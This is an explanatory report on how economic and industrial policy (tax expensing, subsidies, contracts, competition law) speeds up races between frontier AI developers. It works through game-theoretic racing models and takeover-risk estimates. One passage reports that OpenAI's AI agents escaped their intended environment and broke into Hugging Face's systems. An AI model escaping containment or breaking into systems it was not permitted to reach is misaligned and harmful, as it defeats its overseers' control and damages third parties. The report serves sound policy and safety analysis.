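# How economic and industrial policy speeds up AI capability races, and how to redesign it

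## What an AI capability race is and where public policy enters it

An AI capability race is a contest in which developers speed up because there is a reward for reaching a new level of capability before their rivals. The reward may be commercial, such as customers and profits, or political, such as military advantage for the leader's home country. Governments influence this contest even when they do not mean to. They tax the equipment used to train models, subsidise data centres and power lines, run public computing facilities, buy AI models for their own offices and rule on mergers, usually for the sake of growth, jobs, sovereignty or defence. Some of these measures also make faster development cheaper or increase the winner's reward, and developers who hurry may leave less time and money for safety.

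### Who the developers are and what they buy

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, and SpaceXAI used about 0.6 million. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI.

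It is unclear exactly which companies count as frontier developers, because developers have not agreed on a measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A government that wants to limit a benefit or a duty to frontier developers has to choose a measure, and different measures will include different companies.

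These developers spend most of their money on compute: the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and the rest to staff and other costs. Those figures are approximate and come from press reports. The Chinese developer Minimax, whose accounts are public, spent only $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, but that too was a little under half of its expenses. Spending has since grown very fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

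OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A tax break on equipment goes first to its owner, and it benefits the developer only if it lowers the rent.

Safety work needs compute too. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips, so compute spent on one is unavailable for the others. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its compute that goes to making models less likely to cause harm. Public figures for it are scarce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated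 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the snapshot covered one week and put safety work at an estimated 6 percent of research compute. If research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute, as the 2025 spending figures suggest, its safety share was between 3 and 4 percent.

### What the build-out costs

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. He puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Equipment is about two-thirds of the total, so a policy that lowers the price of chips affects a much larger share of the cost than one that lowers the price of land or construction.

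Five large US firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent a combined $97 billion or so on capital investment in 2020. By 2025 they were spending more than $400 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections above $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from the firms' operations for the first time. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. The two figures are similar partly by chance, since the five firms' total includes construction abroad and other purchases, while Furman's covers everyone building data centres in the US.

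Much of this capacity is never used to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and that the combined share of the five leading developers was probably under half. Only part of the general support for data centres therefore reaches frontier developers, although that part may grow much larger within a few years.

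Money does not seem to have been the tightest limit so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of that for chips that Anthropic will lease, at 8.5 percent interest on the riskiest portion. Credit has since become more expensive. In October 2026, *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Anthropic was seeking further chip financing at yields above 10 percent. If that continues, a given amount of public money will speed up development more than it would have at the start of the year.

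Sites with a working power connection are scarcer. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (June 2026) models the economics of building data centres and ranks the time it takes to get power above energy costs and tax incentives. It calculates that a one-year delay would cost a US facility more than a doubling of electricity prices. Granting a permit a year earlier may therefore speed up a race more than a generous subsidy would.

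### Why arriving first may pay

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Few companies have ever grown this fast. The investor Xie Siyuan told 吕 that large corporate customers tend to choose the most advanced closed models. He expects users to drift towards mid-tier models while the profits go to the leading companies.

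How long a lead lasts is less certain. Anthropic began the year well behind OpenAI and had overtaken it by the end of July, at $65 billion against a little over $40 billion. Part of that gap arises because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, the reversal suggests that customers move quickly to a better model and could leave it just as quickly. If so, any one lead is worth less than the headline growth implies, though companies compete for the lead again with every new model.

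The argument that winning the race brings a lasting advantage is that a developer that uses AI to automate its own research might gain a permanent lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. This is weaker evidence than a spending decision, because companies write a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and have reason to list every way they might fail. Anthropic's compute commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, are stronger evidence because they are spending decisions.

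The political version of the argument is older. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how US policy circles took up the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" after the release of ChatGPT. According to this idea, whoever built human-level AI first would dominate from then on. Developers make this case too. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that compute is the most important ingredient. As an American buyer of compute, Anthropic stands to gain from this position.

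### Fast progress without a race

Racing is the extra speed that comes from fear of arriving second. A developer with no rivals would still buy more chips, because better models earn more and money now is worth more than money later. One test for racing is whether a developer would slow down if it knew that all its competitors would slow down equally. If it would, some of its speed comes from the race. Growth in compute doesn't by itself show that developers are racing, since a monopolist's spending might also triple each year.

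The available evidence comes mostly from people inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus also treats pacing as something for the whole industry, not one company alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

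This testimony warrants caution. It is easy to talk about restraint, and the New York legislator Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Developers can also stop on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI paused part of its model development in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

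Gan has tried to estimate how much racing speeds up AI development. In his model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces it. The 69 months is the model's result, but it depends on equally uncertain guesses about danger.

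Definitions of racing often include the harm it may cause. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes competitive dynamics as rapid development for strategic or economic advantage that increases the risk of unsafe releases. It is better to define racing separately from its harm, because a measure might speed up a race without cutting safety work, or cut safety work without changing any developer's speed. There is still good reason to expect the two to be linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer, which leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent them.

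### What "inadvertently" means

A measure speeds up a race inadvertently when the added danger is a side effect of something else the government wants. In the simplest case, the government is not thinking about AI capability at all. For example, a legislature may let firms write off machinery faster to increase investment, and some of that machinery turns out to be AI chips. In other cases, the government wants its country to lead in AI and either regards any loss of safety as a drawback or does not consider it.

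Some officials openly accept speed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country cannot pause because China will not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that takes this view intends to speed up AI, though not to create the danger that results. It won't reject a measure just because the measure makes AI arrive sooner, so it is more useful to ask whether the country could gain the same lead with less risk.

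Claims about a race also shape policy. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued that industry and national-security figures were using the contest with China to resist regulation of large technology companies, while governments moved quickly towards more state support. The institute is a critic of those companies, but its argument is still useful when reading a measure's stated purpose, because supporters may describe a race in order to win a subsidy.

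Safety policy can leave the pace of a race unchanged. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster.

### Five kinds of measure

The AI Now Institute lists direct investment, tax credits, public-private programmes, access to government assets for AI developers, and competition policy as forms of industrial policy for AI. To judge how such policies affect a race, we can group them into five kinds.

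| Measure | Usual stated purpose | Who receives the help | What it may change in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rules | More business investment and research | Owners of equipment and firms that employ researchers; developers that rent gain only through lower prices | The cost of compute and of research |
| Subsidies, including cheap loans and help with sites and power | Local jobs, regional growth, secure supply | Chipmakers, data-centre builders, power companies | The cost of compute and the date when it becomes available |
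| Public computing | Access for universities and small firms; sovereignty | Researchers, start-ups, sometimes one national developer | The number of contestants, or the amount of safety research if the computer time goes there |
| Purchasing | Better public services; defence | Developers that win contracts | The size of the prize, especially if the first or most capable model takes the whole contract |
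| Competition law | Lower prices, more choice, innovation | Customers, new entrants and smaller rivals | The number of contestants and how much the leader can keep |

The last column lists possible effects. Whether a particular tax credit or contract has the listed effect depends on its terms and on what the recipient would have done without it.

### The order of work

Judging a measure takes five steps. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

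1. Find what the measure changes. Follow the help to the party that finally benefits, then ask whether it makes speed cheaper, makes winning more valuable or alters the number of contestants. If it does none of these, it is unlikely to affect the race, whatever its budget.

2. Value the help in money per year, and compare it with the recipient's costs. Check first which support those costs already include. Epoch AI, for example, puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $8.5 billion, and that figure assumes no sales tax because most US states exempt the equipment.

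3. Estimate the added speed. Only compute that would not otherwise exist, or would have come later, counts. More compute also brings less than a proportional gain: Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability.

4. Check the effect on safety separately. Does the safety share fall, or the time for testing before release? A measure that adds a little speed and a lot of safety research could leave the public safer than before.

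5. Redesign the measure so that it still delivers the jobs, services or security it was meant for, but pays less for arriving first. This may be as simple as changing who qualifies, or it may require a condition that every competing developer has to meet.

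## Which part of the race a policy changes

A subsidy can make AI arrive sooner without giving any developer a new reason to hurry, while a government contract can give every developer such a reason even if it pays for no chips. Telling these effects apart requires a model of how a developer decides how fast to go. Economists built the first such models for patents, and Gan has adapted the approach to AI.

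### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay an upfront sum for research. A larger sum makes early success more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. When more firms compete, each one spends less, but the first success comes earlier because more firms are trying. Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for society, because part of the gain from hurrying is a better chance of beating rivals, and society doesn't benefit from one firm getting the reward instead of another.

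In *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply to Loury, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption so that firms pay for research month by month until one wins. Each firm then spends more, not less, as the number of rivals grows, although it still spends too much. AI developers are somewhere between the two cases, since they rent compute as they go but also sign commitments that last for years, so theory alone cannot settle whether a new rival makes each existing developer spend more on research. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also concluded that competition can make research faster than is socially optimal.

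In most of these early models no firm can pull ahead, because past research has no effect on the chance of success today. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), firms can build up experience. Firms that are nearly level compete hard, but a firm with no hope of overtaking the leader drops out. A subsidy that brings a lagging developer level could therefore revive a race that was about to end.

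### Races that endanger everyone

Too much speed in a patent race mostly wastes money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which too much speed can also cause a disaster. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

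Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These two effects balance when safety equals m/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and m is the range over which capability varies. (If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.) With two teams and both e and m equal to 1, safety is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and no race ends in disaster.

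A policy can therefore reduce danger by making it less bad to lose, even if the number of teams stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, the winner's safety also depends on its lead over the second team, so a closer race is more dangerous.

In that model even the smallest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but allows luck to affect who wins. It concludes that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on the chance of victory. This is useful for policy because a government may be able to change the size of that effect. But neither model measures the harm or benefit of a month's delay.

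### How Gan's model works

Gan follows a group of equal developers from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists.

1. Each developer chooses a research share, which is the fraction of its compute that goes to improving capability. Its safety share stays at 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A larger research share brings earlier arrival, though halving research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays it only from 18 months to about 22.

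2. Research creates danger for everyone. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and it builds up each month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both over time, and in the baseline a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out the future profits of all of them.

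3. Arrival dates affect who wins the prize, meaning the reward that goes only to the leader. Each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by a fixed percentage. The contest sensitivity, k, sets that percentage. In the baseline k is 0.075 a month, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, up from 33 percent. If k were zero, the prize would be a lottery.

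4. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business of a certain value, and the winner also gets the prize. Gan sets the prize at three times what each survivor keeps. Developers prefer money sooner, and discount it at 0.25 percent for each month they have to wait.

The prize share, p, is the prize divided by the value of the whole industry. If three developers each keep 1 and the prize is 3, the industry is worth 6 and p is 0.50.

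### Deriving the racing hurdle

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to know how much danger a delay would remove. Gan calls this the value of a month, V, defined as the fall in total hazard when all developers take one month longer. At the baseline racing speed, V is 8.3 percent a month, so one more month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

V is positive only because safety research makes progress during a delay. Without that progress, a delay would only prolong the time we live with dangerous models, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down. So if safety research achieves little, a policy that only delays development will do little good.

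Now take one of N equal developers, and suppose it could arrive slightly earlier than planned. Its own research causes one Nth of the industry's danger, so each month it saves adds V/N to the hazard. In return it gets two benefits:

- It receives its money a month sooner, which is worth the discount rate, r.
- It is more likely to win. In the baseline, a one-month lead raises its chance from 33.3 to 35 percent. That extra 1.7 points of a prize worth 3 comes to 0.05. The developer's expected stake is 2 (a third of the prize, plus the 1 that it keeps anyway), so the gain is 2.5 percent of the stake. In general it is k(N − 1)p/N.

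The developer stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two benefits:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the cut in danger that a racing developer would require before accepting one more month of delay. For three developers it has three parts, in percent a month:

0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = about 8.3

The 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience. The 0.50 comes from the hazard externality, which is the danger that a developer's speed adds for others and that the developer therefore ignores. The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

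Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the group takes into account all the danger its members impose on one another. Impatience is the only remaining reason not to delay, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer requires 33 times as much safety in exchange for a month's delay. In Gan's model, the common rule cuts research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. This outcome is best for the developers' joint profits, not for society, because the model leaves out what customers would gain from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

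A developer might ignore even more of the danger than this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision entirely. That would fairly describe a developer that expects the same disaster whether it races or not. Gan's developers count a share of the danger because they know their own research adds to it.

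### A contract that enlarges the prize

Suppose a government reserves a set of large AI contracts for whichever developer comes out ahead. The contracts raise the prize from 3 to 4.5 times what each survivor keeps. The prize share rises from 0.50 to 4.5/7.5, or 0.60, and the racing hurdle becomes

0.25 + 0.50 + 9.0 = about 9.8 percent a month

The hurdle has risen by less than a fifth, but in this model that has a very large effect on speed. Gan's results imply that V is about 6.8 percent a month when developers put 25 percent of their compute into research, 8.3 percent at 50 percent and 8.9 percent at 75 percent. Even at 95 percent, the most they can use without cutting the safety share, V is only about 9.2 percent. That is still below the new hurdle, so every developer puts 95 percent of its compute into research. Arrival takes 14.6 months, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81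 percent.

A real developer would not go that far, because it needs revenue from customers. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The government could instead promise the same money as equal contracts to all three developers, whoever arrives first. Each survivor would then keep 1.5, and the prize would stay at 3. The industry is still worth 7.5, so the prize share falls to 3/7.5, or 0.40, and the hurdle falls to about 6.8. Research drops to roughly 25 percent of compute, arrival takes about 22 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 66 percent. Because total spending is the same in both cases, we cannot tell from a purchasing programme's budget whether it encourages racing.

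### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The contest makes up most of the hurdle, but removing the contest would not necessarily remove most of the danger. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under racing with that under a common rule, and asks how much of the difference is due to the contest. The answer depends on which force he removes first and how dangerous he assumes full-speed development to be.

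| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 75 percent case, if the prize becomes a lottery and nothing else changes, research falls to 0.33 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 12 percent, which closes nearly the whole gap. If each developer first has to count all the danger from its own research, its hurdle falls to 2.75 percent a month and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Making the prize a lottery after that closes only the rest of the gap.

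The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every private benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large. So a government gains less from shrinking the prize if it already makes developers pay for the danger they create, for example through strict liability, than if it has no such rule. At the lower hazard level, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does, and a policy aimed only at the prize would leave more of the problem in place.

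### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months are based on a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which tentatively proposes ways to slow AI development. The scenario also includes the three companies, the 75 percent chance of AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and a 40 percent chance if regulators cap the risk. The project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

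Contest sensitivity is even less certain, because Gan fitted it to the assumed racing speed rather than measuring it from customers or markets. The contest's contribution is large mostly because of this fitting. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest.

Because there is less danger in the 25 percent case, k has to fall from 0.075 to about 0.01 to produce the same racing speed. A year's head start then multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. We can't determine from the calibration which value better describes the real market. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, developers would exceed the assumed speed even if they weren't competing. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should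 be higher than these general estimates.

His developers also choose one research share and never change it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. When the danger is low, simple racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. This gives some reason to doubt that developers would keep racing if they believed the risk of catastrophe was 75 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. A defence contract that requires secrecy could therefore encourage racing even if it didn't increase the prize.

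The formula is still useful for sorting policies. A larger prize share or higher contest sensitivity raises the hurdle for any positive values of the inputs, so we can often tell the direction of a policy's effect without knowing how dangerous AI is. Estimates of the size of the effect are much harder to defend.

### Questions to ask of a measure

The table applies the formula to several hypothetical measures. Each row starts from the baseline hurdle of 8.3 percent a month and changes one thing.

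| Question | Example | New hurdle, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Does it enlarge the prize? | Contracts for the leader raise the prize by half | 9.8 |
| Does it raise what every survivor keeps? | The same money, split equally | 6.8 |
| Does it make timing count for more? | Contest sensitivity doubles | 15.8 |
| Does it make timing count for less? | Contest sensitivity halves | 4.5 |
| Does it add a rival? | A fourth developer reaches the frontier | 10.6 |
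| Does it cheapen compute for all? | Every developer gets the same discount | 8.3 |
| Does it cheapen compute for one? | One developer gets a discount | No single figure, because the developers are no longer equal |

Money from a policy is part of the prize if a developer that came second would not receive it. A procurement budget that goes to several suppliers is mostly not part of the prize. A research grant might be, if only the developer with the best model can realistically qualify. The prize can also be political. A government that promises to protect its "national champion" from foreign takeover or regulation makes that title more valuable without spending anything.

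How much a reward depends on timing is separate from how large it is. Suppose two governments each offer a $5 billion contract. One awards a ten-year contract to the first developer whose model passes a test. The other holds a new competition every year, so a developer that arrives six months late can still win most of the money. Only the first contract makes a lead of a few months decisive. In Gan's model, halving contest sensitivity cuts research's share of compute to 8 percent, lengthens the period to about 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. An official who cannot reduce the size of a contract may still be able to change how much it depends on timing.

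One policy can change several parts of the race at once. If a government gives exclusive use of a public supercomputer to whichever developer has the best model, it lowers that developer's compute costs, and access to the machine becomes part of the prize for everyone who hopes to qualify next time.

Cheap public loans also have mixed effects. They make compute more affordable, but they may make developers more patient, since developers pay less interest while they wait. The second effect is small, because lowering the discount rate by one percentage point a year reduces the racing hurdle by only 0.25 points.

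### More speed without more racing

Suppose a new tax rule gives all three developers 10 percent more compute for the same money. This changes none of the terms in the racing hurdle, since the prize is the same size, there are still three developers, and nobody has gained a lead. If each developer keeps half of its compute in research, they all arrive after about 17.5 months, two weeks sooner than before. They arrive sooner because equipment is cheaper, not because they are more afraid of coming second.

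The public is still slightly less safe, because the developers have had two fewer weeks for safety research. In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 76 percent.

In Gan's model, developers would not speed up at all in this example. They choose how much research to do without regard to its price, so they would do as much as before and give the additional compute to customers. That is unrealistic for a developer that is short of chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources per firm always make AGI arrive earlier, but can raise or lower the risk.

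A discount for one developer is different because it creates a lead. If the discount lets that developer arrive three months before two level rivals, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 38 percent. The effect on the incentive to keep racing depends on how close the race was. Gan's formulas imply that a one-year lead lowers the reward for saving another month by about 16 percent for the leader and 6 percent for each follower, because the outcome is less uncertain. Fudenberg and colleagues, studying patents, and Armstrong and colleagues, studying safety, likewise found that racing is fiercest when the contestants are nearly level.

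Helping a close follower is therefore more likely to intensify a race than giving the same help to a clear leader. Governments that back a national champion are often helping a follower, since a country whose developer is well ahead has less reason to subsidise it. If two governments give their champions the same discount, neither developer gains a lead, but both can advance faster.

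## What federal tax rules are worth to AI developers

In July 2025 the US Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that lets companies deduct equipment and research costs sooner and deduct more of the interest they pay. These rules cover the servers that AI developers use, though Congress did not write them for AI. In Gan's model, a discount on compute for every developer does not change the racing hurdle, so the effect on the race depends on how much extra compute the rules lead to and which developers get it.

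### What the 2025 law changed

Permanent expensing of equipment is the costliest of the three provisions relevant here. Expensing lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment from its taxable profit in the year it invests, rather than over several years. *Big Tech's big Trump tax win* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that servers, networking equipment and cooling equipment qualify. Most buildings do not, so companies deduct their cost over 39 years.

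*A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy, 2025) describes the changes and gives their official cost estimates.

| Provision | Earlier law | Since 2025 | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Immediate deduction of 40 percent of the cost in 2025, 20 percent in 2026 and nothing extra from 2027 | Immediate deduction of the whole cost, permanently | $363 billion |
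| Domestic research | Deduction spread over five years, from 2022 | Immediate deduction, as before 2022 | $141 billion |
| Interest | Deductible up to 30 percent of earnings after depreciation | Deductible up to 30 percent of earnings before depreciation | $61 billion |

The interest rule matters most to companies with a lot of equipment. Suppose a company earns $10 billion before depreciation and deducts $8 billion for servers. Under the old rule, it could deduct interest of up to 30 percent of the remaining $2 billion, or $0.6 billion. Now the limit is 30 percent of the full $10 billion, or $3 billion. But some multinationals lose out because the same law excludes their foreign income from the calculation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Rethink US Debt Placement After GOP Tax Law* (2026).

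Critics estimate a much higher cost for expensing. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, puts it at around $2 trillion over ten years. She measures the cost against a system in which deductions roughly follow an asset's loss of value, while the official estimate measures it against early 2025 law, which already allowed faster deductions.

### What expensing is worth on a server

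Without expensing, a company would deduct the cost of a server over six tax years. The table shows the deductions on a $100 server, the tax they save at the 21 percent corporate rate, and the present value of that saving at a 7 percent annual discount rate.

| Tax year | Deduction | Tax saved | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| 2 | $32.00 | $6.72 | $6.28 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $4.03 | $3.52 |
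| 4 | $11.52 | $2.42 | $1.97 |
| 5 | $11.52 | $2.42 | $1.85 |
| 6 | $5.76 | $1.21 | $0.86 |
| Total | $100.00 | $21.00 | $18.68 |

With expensing, the company saves the whole $21 in the first year. The gain over $18.68 is $2.32, or about 2.3 percent of the price. A one-gigawatt campus holds roughly $27 billion of computing equipment, so expensing is worth about $600 million to its owner. A state that waives a 6 percent sales tax on the same equipment saves the owner more.

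A company that spends $100 on chips saves $21 of tax under either expensing or the old schedule, but expensing raises the first year's saving from $4.20 to $21. In effect, the government lends the company the extra $16.80 without interest, and the company repays it through higher tax over the next five years. Some press coverage has called expensing a 20 percent discount on chips, which confuses a deduction with a subsidy.

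The loan is worth more to a company that finds it hard to borrow. At a discount rate of 10 percent, closer to what Anthropic was offering lenders in October 2026, the gain rises to 3.1 percent of the price. The first-year cash is about $4.5 billion on the $27 billion of equipment, much more than the lasting gain. To get that cash, the owner needs enough taxable profit to deduct the cost from. A company making a loss has to carry the deduction forward to a later year.

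### The effect on the yearly cost of compute

Economists who study investment usually work with the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of using a unit of equipment after financing, wear and tax. A company buys equipment as long as it expects to earn at least this much from it. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) gives a formula that, for equipment without a tax credit, reduces to:

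user cost = (r + δ) × (1 − τz) / (1 − τ)

Here r is the return investors require after inflation, δ is the share of its value the equipment loses each year, τ is the tax rate, and z is the value today of the deductions on each dollar spent. Under the six-year schedule z is 0.89, so the tax terms equal (1 − 0.187)/0.79, or 1.029. Expensing raises z to 1, which reduces the tax terms to 1 and lowers the user cost by nearly 3 percent.

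The Congressional Research Service estimates that computing equipment loses about 27 percent of its value a year. At that rate, and with a required return of 5 percent, using $1,000 of servers for a year costs $332 under the old schedule and $323 with expensing. AI chips may lose value faster than ordinary computers, but that would not change the percentage saving.

The 2025 law had a smaller effect than this at first, because the 2017 tax law still allowed some expensing. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately until the end of 2022, then reduced the share they could deduct immediately by 20 percentage points a year.

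| Year of purchase | Gain over earlier law, percent of price | Gain on $27 billion of equipment | Fall in user cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | $0.4 billion | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 1.9 | $0.5 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 onwards | 2.3 | $0.6 billion | 2.8% |

Once the tax terms cancel, the user cost is the same as it would be without a profits tax. This is why Batchelder describes expensing as an exemption for normal profits, the return investors need to make an investment worthwhile. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the equipment's cost through the deduction and takes 21 percent of what the equipment earns. Profits above the normal level are still fully taxed, so a developer that wins a very lucrative market pays 21 percent of those extra profits. The runner-up pays the same rate on its smaller profits, and the prize share in Gan's formula does not change.

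### Research costs and the research credit

Immediate deduction works the same way for research costs, including salaries. Between 2022 and 2024, companies spread their deductions for domestic research over five years, taking half a year's deduction in the first and last tax years. At a 7 percent discount rate, deducting everything at once instead is worth about 3.2 percent of the amount spent.

The research credit, which dates from the 1980s, is more generous than expensing. A credit reduces the company's tax bill directly, while a deduction only reduces its taxable profit. The Congressional Research Service puts the credit's average value at 8.18 percent of qualifying spending. The company must reduce its deductions by the amount of the credit, so the net gain is about 6.5 percent. If a company could claim that rate on $27 billion of chips, it would gain about $1.7 billion, nearly three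 times what it gains from expensing.

Companies can claim the credit for supplies only if they are testing them in an experiment, and whether chips qualify is in dispute. Heer (2026), in *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes*, quotes a New York Times investigation reporting that Meta classifies its data centres as "pilot models". Meta reportedly claims the credit for the chips inside them. It says the facilities require real experimentation. ITEP, a left-leaning tax research group, objects in *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* that the credit should not pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs to run its business.

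Meta used the credit to cut its federal tax by $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and nearly $4 billion in 2025, according to a senators' letter described in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). Those totals include credit for ordinary research, and the senators have asked Meta how much came from chips and other data-centre materials. If the tax authorities accept Meta's claim for those materials, other owners of AI data centres can make the same claim.

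Developers that train models on rented chips may already be able to claim the research tax credit, because it covers payments for the use of computers in qualifying research.

### How borrowing turns the tax into a subsidy

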